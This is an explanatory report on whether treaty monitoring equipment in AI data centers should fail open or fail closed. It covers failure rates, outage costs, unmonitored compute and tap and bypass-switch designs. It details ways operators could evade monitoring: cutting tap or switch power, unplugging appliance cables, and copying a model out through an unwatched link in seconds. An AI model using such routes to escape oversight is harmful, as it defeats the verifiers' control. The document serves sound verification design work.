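# Fail-Open or Fail-Closed: What an AI Facility Should Do When Treaty Monitoring Equipment Breaks

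## What fail-open and fail-closed mean in a monitored AI facility

Fail-open and fail-closed are engineers' terms for what happens to a flow when the device that guards or measures it breaks. The flow continues if the device fails open and stops if it fails closed. A firewall that crashes, for example, lets through either all traffic or none, and somebody has to decide beforehand which. The same decision arises for AI because researchers have proposed fitting monitoring devices to the data centers where companies train and run large AI models, and some of those devices will break.

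### The agreement and the two parties

The devices would help verify compliance with an international agreement. For example, two rival states (usually the United States and China in these discussions) might agree that nobody may deploy a powerful new model widely before it has passed certain tests. Neither state will trust the other to comply without verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so the checks have to work even against a government determined to hide what it is doing.

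The operator is the party that runs the monitored facility, together with its government. Technical papers call it the "prover" because it has to prove its claims. The verifier is the party or body that relies on the monitoring equipment to check those claims. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a worst case in which each side is a government working with all its domestic companies. It also assumes that the operator wants to break the rules without being detected, that the verifier wants to steal the operator's models, code and data, and that neither trusts complex chips made by the other. Cankaya therefore proposes monitoring equipment that sits outside the AI chips. Technicians could add it to existing data centers within weeks or months, and it would ideally cost less than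 1 percent as much as the hardware it monitors.

No agreement of this kind exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. One of them, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), concedes that the political will for it "does not exist today". The United States and China have since taken two smaller steps, neither of which limits AI development. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). By late November Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military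 AI*, 2026).

The equipment is at the research stage too. Most of the approaches that Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still needed years of work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, were more hopeful. They thought existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but that others would need major investment. Some of the work has reached the laboratory. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips and mentions another group's prototype of a device that limits how much data chips can exchange. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, present a detailed design for a monitoring gateway and a Python simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, whereas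 a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Other teams have built comparable traffic-cleaning devices that do reach that speed. As recently as November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and needed further testing. So nobody has a record of how treaty equipment fails in service, and any claims about its failures have to be based on designs and on similar equipment in other industries.

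### The terms and their relatives

A monitoring device in an AI facility is fail-open if the traffic or power it monitors keeps flowing when the device fails, and fail-closed if that flow stops.

Electricians and network engineers use "open" in opposite senses. An open circuit carries no current, so a relay in a data center's power supply that "fails open" in the electrician's sense shuts the data center down, which a network engineer would call failing closed. Since a treaty would cover both network and power equipment, its drafters should spell out the result ("the power stays on") next to the term.

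Makers of door locks use the terms "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" instead. A fail-safe lock releases when the power goes out, so that people can leave a burning building, while a fail-secure lock stays shut to keep people from getting in. "Safe" here means safe for the people inside. The word is unhelpful in a treaty because the operator and the verifier would disagree about which outcome it describes.

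Computer security has a similar idea called "fail-safe defaults," which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included in a 1975 list of principles for protecting information. It holds that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They argued partly that people who are wrongly refused access will soon complain, whereas wrongly granted access may go unnoticed for a long time. The same reasoning applies to treaty monitoring. An operator whose facility has shut down because a monitoring device failed will report the failure within minutes, but one whose facility is still running has no reason to. The principle also assumes that refusing access does little harm, which is less true here. Losing access to a file for an afternoon is a nuisance, but stopping a large data center for that long is much more disruptive.

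### Which devices can stop a facility

A broken device can stop a facility only if the facility's traffic or power runs through it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* distinguishes two kinds of network tap, a device that copies traffic for monitoring. An active tap is inline, meaning it receives the traffic, processes it and sends it on, so the link depends on it. A passive tap is a piece of glass that diverts part of the light in an optical fiber to a recorder beside the link. If the recorder loses power or catches fire, the link keeps working. Similarly, a relay in the power supply can cut the power, but a sensor clamped around the cable cannot.

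Equipment beside the path therefore fails open by default. To make it fail closed, the parties have to add either a switch that acts when the recorder stops responding or a rule that requires people to act. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a rule, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it. Where verification cannot give assurance, the operator must power the hardware off, and the verifier keeps checking that it stays off. That amounts to a fail-closed rule, even if every sensor in the building fails open. Powered inline equipment fails closed by default because it forwards nothing when it loses power, so engineers who want it to fail open have to add a bypass.

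Cankaya favors putting the inline boxes, which can stop a facility, on its north-south links. These few links carry all communication between the data center and the outside world, including customers' requests, the models' answers and the engineers' instructions. The compute fabric is the fast internal network that joins AI chips so that they can work on one job, and it carries the intermediate numbers of the calculation. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips serving a model to customers needs less than 1 gigabit per second of north-south traffic, and that a site with 200,000 chips needs about 600. The compute fabric carries so much more traffic, and is so sensitive to delay, that Cankaya considers only random sampling practical there, preferably with passive taps. A little delay does no harm on the north-south links, where active taps can also erase messages that an operator might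 hide in the timing or headers of the traffic.

When those links stop, customers get no answers and engineers can send no instructions, but the chips can continue a job that is already loaded unless their power is cut. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway is meant to keep the results of a covert workload from leaving, and does not directly prevent the workload itself. Failing closed may therefore be enough if the verifier is worried about a party secretly getting ahead in deployment, but it is less reassuring if the verifier is worried about the training itself.

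### Work, evidence and alarm

After a fault, the facility's work, the recording of evidence, and the alarm that alerts the verifier to a problem can each stop or continue.

In the designs above, the evidence consists mostly of hash commitments. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, and any change to the data produces a completely different string. The tap hashes the traffic as it passes and sends the verifier only the strings, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some strings at random and asks the operator to produce the matching data inside a sealed checking facility, which releases only a verdict. If the operator has altered the data, the strings will not match.

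If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier makes *k* random challenges, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges give the verifier a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1 percent of the records, however much traffic there was in total. But the formula covers only records that exist. If the tap was dead for an hour, there are no hashes for that hour, so the verifier cannot challenge that hour's traffic. If the operator hands over its own logs afterwards, the verifier will have nothing independent to compare them with.

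The alarm is also separate, since a device can stop recording without anyone outside the building finding out. The table leaves out the two combinations in which the work stops and the recording continues. Those are expensive for the operator, but the verifier still has a full record.

| Facility's work | Recording of evidence | Alarm to the verifier | What the verifier has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Continues | Arrives | A full record, because a spare device took over, and a repair to arrange |
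| Continues | Continues | Does not arrive | Nothing for now, but records to check later |
| Continues | Stops | Arrives | A gap with a known beginning |
| Continues | Stops | Does not arrive | **The worst case:** a gap that the verifier does not know about |
| Stops | Stops | Arrives | No evidence, and a need to confirm that the work really stopped |
| Stops | Stops | Does not arrive | Silence, as after a general power cut |

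"Fail-open" and "fail-closed" specify only the first column. A manufacturer could truthfully describe a tap as fail-open whether it matched the third row or the fourth, but those two cases are very different for a verifier. The fourth and last rows also look alike to a remote verifier, because nothing arrives in either case.

The worst case comes about more easily when a sensor is normally silent. If a tap sends hashes all day, the verifier would notice when they stopped. Cankaya argues in the system overview that a cheating operator would therefore have to shut down the verifier's hardware and also forge plausible output from it. Other sensors in the same proposal, which listen for hidden radio or acoustic signals, send the verifier nothing except an alarm when they detect a violation, so that they cannot leak the operator's secrets. When such a sensor is silent, the verifier cannot tell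 whether its battery is flat or it has detected no violation.

The case in the second row could happen in the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, where the hashes pass through a stage that the operator controls before they reach the verifier. The operator uses this stage to make sure that no secrets travel with the hashes. If it breaks, the verifier receives nothing, even if the tap is working. The system overview suggests a partial remedy, in which the taps sign running summaries of everything they have sent so that missing items can be detected later. It leaves open what alarm channel would be secure enough against a hostile state.

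### What each side fears

If an inline device fails closed, the operator's whole facility depends on hardware that a rival may have built. Cankaya asks that taps be at least as reliable as the network around them and expects that spare hardware can achieve this, which seems reasonable for ordinary breakdowns but does not help much against deliberate ones. A verifier that can make its own tap fail can shut down a competitor's data center whenever it chooses and call it a malfunction, and so can any third party who learns how to crash the device. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A fail-closed tap is such a tool, and it cuts the link without anyone's approval when it breaks.

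The verifier fears that the operator will cause the fault. The equipment is in the operator's building, and Cankaya still lists how to power the taps as an unsolved problem. If the taps ran on the building's own supply and failed open, an operator might only need to trip a breaker to go unobserved for a night. The verifier would probably notice that the hashes had stopped, but couldn't tell from that who was to blame. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but an operator with a broken tap can withhold the evidence without refusing anything.

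In an agreement between two AI powers, each government would be an operator at home and a verifier abroad. Each would presumably prefer fail-open for its own data centers and fail-closed for the other's, but a treaty that treats them equally must apply the same rule to both.

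## What a stopped facility costs and what an unmonitored hour is worth

Two governments that each want fail-open at home and fail-closed abroad will find it easier to agree on a rule if they have a rough estimate of the harm from each kind of failure. Nobody has measured the harm in either case, but arithmetic on an imaginary facility gives a fair idea of its size.

### A facility with 300 taps

A hypothetical data center has 200,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, which is about 780 of the 256-chip units in Cankaya's estimates. It has 300 inline taps monitoring its links, each with a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, and every repair takes 24 hours.

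All three tap figures are assumptions. The 300 is loosely based on Cankaya, whose design for the edge of a site this size has about 300 transceivers (the parts that turn light into electrical signals and back) and about 150 programmable chips. Depending on how an engineer packaged these parts, they might make 150 taps. The other two figures are round numbers.

A mean time between failures of 100,000 hours doesn't mean that a tap lasts for 11 years. It means that a large group of taps will have about one failure for every 100,000 hours of combined running. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

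- failures a year: 300 × 8,760 / 100,000 ≈ 26
- outage a year: 26.3 × 24 ≈ 631 tap-hours

A tap-hour is one tap out of action for one hour. On these assumptions the site has a dead tap about every two weeks.

The 100,000-hour assumption looks reasonable for ordinary network hardware, based on data from Microsoft's network switches. Like a tap, a switch is a powered device that traffic has to pass through. *Surviving switch failures in cloud datacenters* (Singh, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2021) followed more than 180,000 of these switches for three months and counted 4,681 unplanned failures, or about one for every 85,000 hours of running. It also estimated that a switch has a 98 to 98.5 percent chance of running for three months without a failure, which implies a mean of 109,000 to 146,000 hours before a failure if the failure rate is constant. However, one manufacturer's switches failed at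 twice the rate of the others.

The 24-hour repair time is harder to defend. Nearly half of the switch failures that Singh and colleagues timed ended within six minutes, and only a few lasted several hours while staff replaced the device. But *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) reports that data center operators need days to replace optical links. A treaty tap could easily take longer to replace than a switch, since the verifier's technicians may have to travel and both sides will want to inspect the new device. The total outage is proportional to the repair time, so it would be less than 3 tap-hours a year if every fault cleared itself in six minutes and about 1,900 if every repair took three days.

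The arithmetic also assumes that each failure is a separate accident. Unplanned power loss caused about 28 percent of the failures that Singh and colleagues examined closely, and it can disable many devices at once.

### When a dead tap stops only its own traffic

Suppose first that the taps fail closed, the site is serving a model to customers, and each tap carries an equal share of the traffic. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit earns $100,000 a day by producing 50 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) at $2 per million. At that rate, the whole site earns about $78 million a day. One tap's share is about $260,000, so 26 day-long outages a year would cost the operator about $6.8 million.

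The $100,000 is probably too high, even on Cankaya's own figures. The appendix to the same work gives a unit's output as 385,000 tokens a second, based on speeds published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is about 33 billion tokens a day, which would sell for about $67,000 and reduce the yearly loss to about $4.6 million. Both estimates assume that the chips are busy around the clock and that customers buy every token.

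Rental prices give an even lower figure. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a transaction index price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, or about $16,800 a day for a unit. An operator that could move its customers to rented chips elsewhere would therefore lose about $1.2 million a year.

Each tap is out of action for 24 hours in every 100,000, so the operator loses about 0.024 percent of its revenue, whatever the price. The number of taps doesn't change this, because doubling the taps doubles the failures but halves the traffic each one stops. The real loss might be smaller. Singh and colleagues note that most switch failures in Microsoft's data centers don't disturb customers, because the network has other paths, and an AI facility could likewise reroute traffic over another link with a working tap.

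So fail-closed is cheap for this kind of work, though not free. Cankaya prices the parts for the taps at only $885,000, which is less than even the lowest estimate of what a year's outages would cost, and that is an argument for buying duplicates.

### When a dead tap stops everything

Training can be much more sensitive to interruptions. In synchronous training, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then pool their results before any of them starts the next step. If one group of chips drops out, the others have to wait.

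A dead tap on a north-south link would not halt such a job once it is loaded. But it would if the taps sat inline on the links through which the chips pool their results, or if the treaty required the operator to stop training whenever any tap was down. In either case each outage would stop the whole site instead of one three-hundredth of it, and the outages would add up to 631 hours, about 7 percent of the year. (Allowing for overlapping repairs lowers the figure from 7.2 to 6.9 percent.) At October's rental price the lost time is worth about $346 million, 300 times the loss in the previous case. The loss here depends heavily on the number of taps, and would be half as large if the site had 150.

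Restarting also loses work. A training job periodically saves its state in a file called a checkpoint, and after a stop it resumes from the last one. Assuming hourly checkpoints, the average stop would waste half an hour of work, which adds up to about 13 hours a year. That is minor compared with day-long repairs. But if most faults clear on their own in six minutes, restarting accounts for most of the lost time, and a tap that often reboots could be worse than one that occasionally breaks down. Cankaya makes a similar point about links that drop out briefly, and mentions a proposal from Meta to rate network parts by how often they interrupt a job in a year.

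AI chips break far more often than taps would. Cankaya and colleagues take their failure rate from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Scaled up to 200,000 chips, that makes about 96 failures a day, or some 35,000 a year, to which 26 tap failures add little. Tap failures matter because of the day-long wait for repair. An operator can leave out a broken chip and resume from the checkpoint without asking anyone, as it must to keep running through 96 failures a day, but a broken treaty tap may have to stay broken until the other side's technician arrives. Cankaya and colleagues require taps to be at least as reliable as the network, but taps also need to be about as quick to repair.

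The 7 percent may shrink as training methods change. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points to newer asynchronous methods, in which groups of chips don't wait for each other and the job continues even if a whole group is lost. An operator using them would lose closer to 0.024 percent, provided the treaty let the rest of the site keep working.

### What the chips could do unobserved

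If the equipment fails open instead, the operator loses nothing, and the price of the failure is whatever a violator could do before the monitoring comes back. Start with the worst gap, in which nobody can tell what any of the 200,000 chips is doing. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and real jobs reach only part of that speed. At 40 percent utilization, an hour of the whole facility gives:

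200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 operations

Several rules use the number of operations used to train a model as a rough measure of how powerful it is. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The imaginary site would reach that threshold in about 35 hours. Passing it is legal in the EU but brings extra duties, and is becoming common. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

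A treaty might set its limits much lower. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The site would reach the higher limit in three and a half hours and the lower one in about two minutes. In 14 hours, it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations by the draft's estimate.

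These times could easily be shorter. The draft's cost estimates assume 50 percent utilization on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, the 35 hours would fall to 14. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that dangerous capabilities may need less computing over time. A sensible treaty would then lower its thresholds, and each unmonitored hour would matter more.

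One way to estimate what an unmonitored hour is worth to a cheating operator is to ask what it would cost to train a model in secret elsewhere. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that a party hiding from a treaty like the draft would have to spend about $441 million, mostly on hardware, to develop a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train that model, which would take the imaginary site 132 hours. Cheating at the monitored site would therefore save the operator about $3.3 million per unmonitored hour. This figure is crude, partly because a party that bought secret hardware could use it again. By coincidence, it is almost exactly what the whole site earns in an hour at Cankaya's higher price. In money, an hour without any monitoring is therefore worth roughly as much to a dishonest operator as an hour of total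 shutdown costs an honest one, though this doesn't settle much by itself.

A single dead tap leaves a much smaller gap, at least if it hides only its own share of the site. That share is about 667 chips, which could perform 2.3 × 10^22 operations during a 24-hour repair and would need 43 days to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold. All 631 tap-hours of failure in a year would hide only about as much computation as the whole facility performs in two hours, which is too little to train a forbidden model.

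### What could leave through an unwatched link

That result doesn't hold for links to the outside world. According to Cankaya, an operator running a secret job at a monitored site would have to get the instructions in, run the job without leaving a trace, and get the results out. A dead tap on a north-south link would help with the first and last steps, which can be very short. The job itself could run for weeks after the tap was working again, if no other sensor detected it. It could also use all 200,000 chips, even if the link usually carried only a small share of the traffic.

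The largest thing an operator is likely to want to take out is a trained model, which is a file of numbers. A 1-terabyte model is 8 × 10^12 bits, and a 100-gigabit link carries 10^11 bits a second, so the operator could send the whole model out of the building in 80 seconds. A typical switch failure lasts six minutes, which is long enough to send it four times.

With a working tap, the operator would have to hide the model inside permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that slight variations in the answers to customers could carry about 40 megabits a second of hidden data from a site of this size, if the operator controlled every answer and the chips were fully busy. Copying the model at that rate would take a little over two days. Cankaya separately estimates about 100 bits a second for links with strict limits on anything that could carry a hidden message, and at that rate copying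 would take some 2,500 years. Cankaya describes such estimates as informed guesses that need testing. Even at the higher rate, copying the model would take about 2,500 times as long as it would without a working tap.

Smaller results take less time to send. A question to a model and its answer might total tens of kilobytes, which would cross the same link in a few millionths of a second, too quickly for any repair to prevent it.

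### Violation time and repair time

A device can fail open with little risk if a violation would take longer than restoring the monitoring. Otherwise, failing open gives the operator time to finish the violation. The table compares the two times for the imaginary site, using the six minutes of a typical switch failure and the 24-hour repair.

| What the operator does unobserved | Time needed | Possible in 6 minutes? | Possible in 24 hours? |
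|---|---|---|---|
| Copies out a 1-terabyte model at 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Performs 10^22 operations with the whole site | 2 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Performs 10^24 operations with the whole site | 3.5 hours | No | Yes |
| Performs 10^25 operations with the whole site | 35 hours | No | No |
| Performs 10^24 operations with one tap's share of the chips | 43 days | No | No |

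The fourth row is less safe than it looks, because a training job can stop at a checkpoint and resume later. Two 24-hour gaps are therefore as useful to a violator as one 48-hour gap. For computing, the total unmonitored time over a year matters more than the length of any one repair, so any limit on it would have to apply to the yearly total.

The value of an unmonitored hour also depends on how quickly a violation would do harm. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower, and asks how long each would have to respond if the other secretly pushed ahead. In Gan's illustrative example, a response window of just under seven months is enough to keep the agreement going. A day's repair is trivial on that scale, and a verifier who learned of a violation within a week would still have time to act. But Gan assumes that each country's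 stock of computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so the margin shrinks as a secret advance takes less and less time. If the imaginary site grew at the same pace, its 35 hours would fall to about 9 after a year. Also, a verifier can demand that an operator stop a forbidden training run, but can't undo the copying of a model.

Both times depend on what a device monitors, so the best rule can differ between two links in the same building. On a 100-gigabit link to the outside world, the operator can send a terabyte in 80 seconds, while the verifier needs a day to make a repair. Stopping that link costs a small fraction of the site's revenue, which also favors fail-closed. A line that carries only temperature readings and alarms could fail open for a day if it were physically limited to 10 megabits a second, because sending a terabyte in 24 hours takes at least 93 megabits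 a second. The operator could not send out a large model in that time, but could still send instructions or short answers.

Fail-open makes more sense for links deep inside the compute fabric, as long as the taps on the outside links are working. Stopping one internal link may idle the entire site, at about $13 million a day in rental value. A single failed tap there leaves only a small part of the computation unmonitored, and the results still have to leave through a monitored link.

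## Network taps: passive splitters, inline devices and bypass switches

Given the consequences of each kind of failure, it is better for taps to fail closed on links to the outside world and fail open inside the compute fabric. How a tap fails depends on its design and on the fault, since the same device may block traffic when it loses power but let it through when part of its software hangs. A designer therefore has to check how each type of tap responds to at least three faults: a loss of power, a software hang and a cut fiber.

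### Passive taps and dead recorders

An optical link normally has two fibers, one for each direction, so a passive tap contains two splitters. Each splitter sends most of the light on to the far end of the link and the rest down a side fiber, called the monitor leg, to a recorder that hashes the traffic.

If a recorder attached to a passive tap loses power or hangs, the network link keeps working and only the evidence is lost. The tap's optical splitter needs no power, but a recorder on the same supply as the failed equipment stops during an outage. The claim in NEOX Networks' *Understanding Network TAPs vs SPAN Visibility* that monitoring with passive taps continues even during a power outage is therefore true of the splitter but not of such a recorder.

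The effect of a cut fiber depends on where the cut is. A cut between the transmitter and the splitter stops both the traffic and the recording. A cut beyond the splitter stops the traffic, but the recorder still gets a copy of whatever the transmitter keeps sending. A cut in the monitor leg stops only the recording, and only for one direction, so the verifier might have all the questions sent to the data center without any of the answers.

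Crook and Carpenter, in *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, distinguish 400-gigabit transceivers that send four colors of light down one fiber from a parallel type, called DR4, that uses four fibers in each direction. A tap on a DR4 link therefore needs eight splitters. If one of its monitor legs breaks, the recorder still receives three quarters of the bits in that direction, but the transmitter stripes the data across all four fibers, so the remaining bits may not be enough to compute a single valid hash. Cankaya lists this striping among the unsolved problems.

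Inside the compute fabric, one failed device can leave many links unmonitored. Cankaya proposes putting splitters on all 256 of the fast links that join a 256-chip unit to the rest of the site, and connecting their monitor outputs to one optical switch. The switch picks a link at random and passes its light to a processor for hashing. If the switch or the processor fails, sampling stops on all 256 links, though the links keep working. Cankaya estimates that the arrangement would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's price, so a second set would be affordable.

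### How much light a splitter takes

Engineers measure lost light in decibels. A loss of 3 decibels leaves about half the light, a loss of 10 leaves a tenth, and the total loss along a link is the sum of the individual losses. A splitter that passes on a fraction *f* of the light unavoidably loses −10 log₁₀ *f* decibels. Imperfections in the splitter and its joints add as much as 0.3 decibels more, according to Cankaya.

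A 70/30 splitter, which leaves 70 percent of the light on the link, weakens the link's signal by at least 1.5 decibels. Profitap's *MOD-TAP* (2017) lists losses of 1.9 decibels on the link and 6.0 on the monitor leg for its single-mode version. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* lists about 2 and 6.

A fast link may not be able to lose that much light. Every link has a loss budget, the most light it can lose between transmitter and receiver and still work reliably, and budgets have shrunk as speeds have risen. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* lists 12.5 decibels for the 10-megabit Ethernet of 1982, 2.6 for 10-gigabit links in 2004 and 1.5 for 100-gigabit links in 2010. A faster signal gives the receiver less time to collect light for each symbol. Many of the newest links also use four levels of brightness instead of two, so the receiver must distinguish smaller differences.

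The 1.5-decibel budget is for multimode fiber, the wider kind that data centers use over short distances. Profitap's 70/30 multimode splitter loses 2.4 decibels, which exceeds the budget even without counting the cable and connectors. Single-mode fiber, which has a narrower core, has a larger budget. The Ethernet standard allows about 3 decibels for a single-mode 400-gigabit DR4 link, though Cankaya notes that the allowance falls to 2.7 if the connectors reflect too much light.

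Suppose a DR4 link is 100 meters long and has four connectors. By Cankaya's figures, the fiber loses 0.04 decibels and each connector loses 0.35, which leaves 1.56 decibels for a tap. The table shows what would remain with various splitters fitted. The first four rows use Profitap's single-mode losses, and the last two use Cankaya's formula with the full 0.3 decibels for imperfections.

| Split (link/recorder) | Loss on the link (dB) | Loss on the monitor leg (dB) | Left in the link's budget (dB) |
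|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.6 | 3.6 | −2.0 |
| 60/40 | 2.7 | 4.7 | −1.1 |
| 70/30 | 1.9 | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| 80/20 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| 90/10 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 95/5 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 1.0 |

Cankaya treats anything under 0.5 decibels as unworkable, so only the 90/10 and 95/5 splitters qualify, and not by much. Real transceivers often do better than the standard requires, which helps explain how Garland Technology's *SelectTAP™ Fiber Modular Chassis* can offer passive taps for links of up to 800 gigabits. But transmitters grow dimmer with age. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers, where some links received much less light than others, and concludes that even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably raise the failure rate across a large fleet. A splitter can't crash, but it can still cause a weak link to fail, although Profitap advertises its passive tap as having "no point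 of failure".

Giving the recorder less light protects the link but puts the evidence at risk, because as a transmitter ages, the recorder could lose the signal while the link still works. Cankaya calculates that with a 90/10 splitter on a 400-gigabit link, a good ordinary detector would receive between 2.7 decibels more light than it needs and 0.3 decibels less, depending on the transmitter. A 95/5 splitter would halve the recorder's light, so the recorder would need a more sensitive type of detector, which manufacturers already produce in volume. At the next step up in speed, even a 90/10 splitter would probably need an amplifier.

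Passive taps don't suit every link. Cankaya considers them impractical on most multimode links and on the links inside Google's AI clusters, which send light both ways through one fiber and already use much of their optical power budget. Copper cables, which join many of the chips within a rack, carry electrical signals. A tap there has to read the signal and resend it, so the link depends on the tap.

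### Active taps

An active tap that loses power takes the link down unless traffic has a way around it. Niagara Networks, a manufacturer, notes that copper taps always need power, and fits its own with circuitry that keeps traffic flowing when the power fails. Most customers want this, but treaty negotiators who bought such a tap for its recording ability would also be buying a fail-open device, perhaps without realizing it.

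A software hang has less predictable results. Cankaya wants the tap's functions to run on a programmable chip with very simple logic and possibly no software, which should make hangs rarer, but such chips can still lock up. If the forwarding circuit stops, traffic stops. The tap's laser may stay on, though, and the network equipment at either end may then treat the link as healthy and keep sending packets into it instead of rerouting them. If only the hashing stops, the link keeps working but the active tap produces no evidence, as with a passive tap whose recorder has failed.

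A cut fiber takes the link down, as it would without a tap. But an active tap divides the link into two segments, each with its own light source. Unless the tap turns off its laser on the intact side, the equipment there has no sign that anything is wrong.

### How a bypass switch works

Companies faced this problem long before anyone proposed AI treaties, because they put firewalls and other security appliances inline and didn't want a crashed firewall to take down the office. Their usual remedy is a bypass switch, a separate device with two ports for the network and two for the appliance. It works like this:

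1. In normal operation, traffic enters from the network, goes out to the appliance, comes back and continues on its way.
2. At regular intervals the switch adds a small heartbeat packet to the traffic going to the appliance. A working appliance forwards it like any other packet, and the switch removes it when it returns.
3. If a heartbeat doesn't return in time, the switch counts a miss. After several misses in a row it connects the two network ports directly, and traffic flows past the appliance.
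4. The switch keeps sending heartbeats to the appliance. When enough of them have returned, it puts the appliance back into the path.
5. If the bypass switch itself loses power, a relay moves to its resting position and connects the network ports. In copper equipment the relay joins wires, and in optical equipment it redirects the light. Either way the path needs no electricity.

The engineer who installs the switch usually chooses the heartbeat interval and the number of missed heartbeats that triggers the bypass. If the interval is *I*, the switch waits a time *W* for each heartbeat, and it acts after *n* misses, then it acts between (*n* − 1)*I* + *W* and *nI* + *W* after the failure. With a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, a wait of 100 milliseconds and three misses, the delay is 300 to 400 milliseconds. An optical relay then typically takes some milliseconds to move. The transceivers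 at either end also have to lock on to the new signal, which can take longer than everything else.

Shorter intervals between heartbeats would reveal a fault sooner but also cause more false alarms. Suppose that the 300 taps in the imaginary facility each get a heartbeat every 10 milliseconds, or 8.64 million a day, and that a healthy tap drops one heartbeat in 10,000 at random. A switch that acted on two misses in a row would act wrongly about 26 times a day across the site, while one that waited for three would do so about once a year. Real misses tend to cluster when an appliance is busy, so the true figures would be worse, but the calculation shows why a switch shouldn't act on a single miss.

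A bypass switch that is slow to react to a hung appliance inconveniences the operator more than the verifier, because no unrecorded traffic gets through while the appliance is blocking the link. The monitoring gap begins when the switch connects the network ports to each other, and it lasts until the appliance is back in the path.

The heartbeat has two weaknesses as a safeguard for evidence. It tests only whether packets pass through the appliance, so if the appliance stops hashing but keeps forwarding packets, every heartbeat still returns on time and the switch does nothing. The switch also can't distinguish a crashed appliance from an unplugged one. If someone pulls out the cable between the switch and the appliance, the facility's traffic will bypass the appliance within a second or so.

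### Reverse bypass

Some switches have a setting called reverse bypass, which takes the network link down when heartbeats are missed instead of connecting it. Ordinary companies use it where they have a second link with its own working firewall. The network equipment detects the dead link and moves the traffic to the other one, so all of it is still inspected. In a treaty, reverse bypass would be the fail-closed setting, and it would cause the operator little disruption as long as another monitored link had room for the traffic.

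The reverse bypass setting works only while the switch has power. If the switch's relay rests in the connected position, the link fails closed when the tap hangs but fails open when the switch loses power. An operator could then get around the fail-closed rule by cutting the switch's power. A fail-closed link therefore needs a relay that rests in the disconnected position, and a treaty's technical annex should specify this separately from the reverse bypass setting.

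In the table, the bypass switch itself still has power.

| Design | Tap or recorder loses power | Forwarding hangs | Only the recording hangs | Someone cuts the fiber to the tap or recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive tap | Link up, no evidence | Cannot happen | Link up, no evidence | Link up, no evidence in that direction |
| Active tap alone | Link down | Link down | Link up, no evidence | Link down |
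| Active tap with bypass | Link up after a short break, no evidence | Link up after a short break, no evidence | Link up, no evidence | Link up after a short break, no evidence |
| Active tap with reverse bypass | Link down | Link down | Link up, no evidence | Link down |

The fourth column is the same for every design. A fail-closed rule that relies only on heartbeats through the forwarding path won't trigger when the recorder stops working. The tap needs an internal link between recording and forwarding, so that it stops forwarding when it can no longer hash.

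### "No bypass" and the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya's first functional requirement for treaty taps is "no bypass", meaning that all traffic into and out of the AI servers must pass through at least one tap. This is mainly a defense against operators who secretly route traffic around the taps, but a bypass switch does the same thing openly. Cankaya also requires taps to be at least as reliable as the network. The networking industry's standard way of achieving that is a bypass switch, so a tap designed to meet only one of the two requirements could violate the other.

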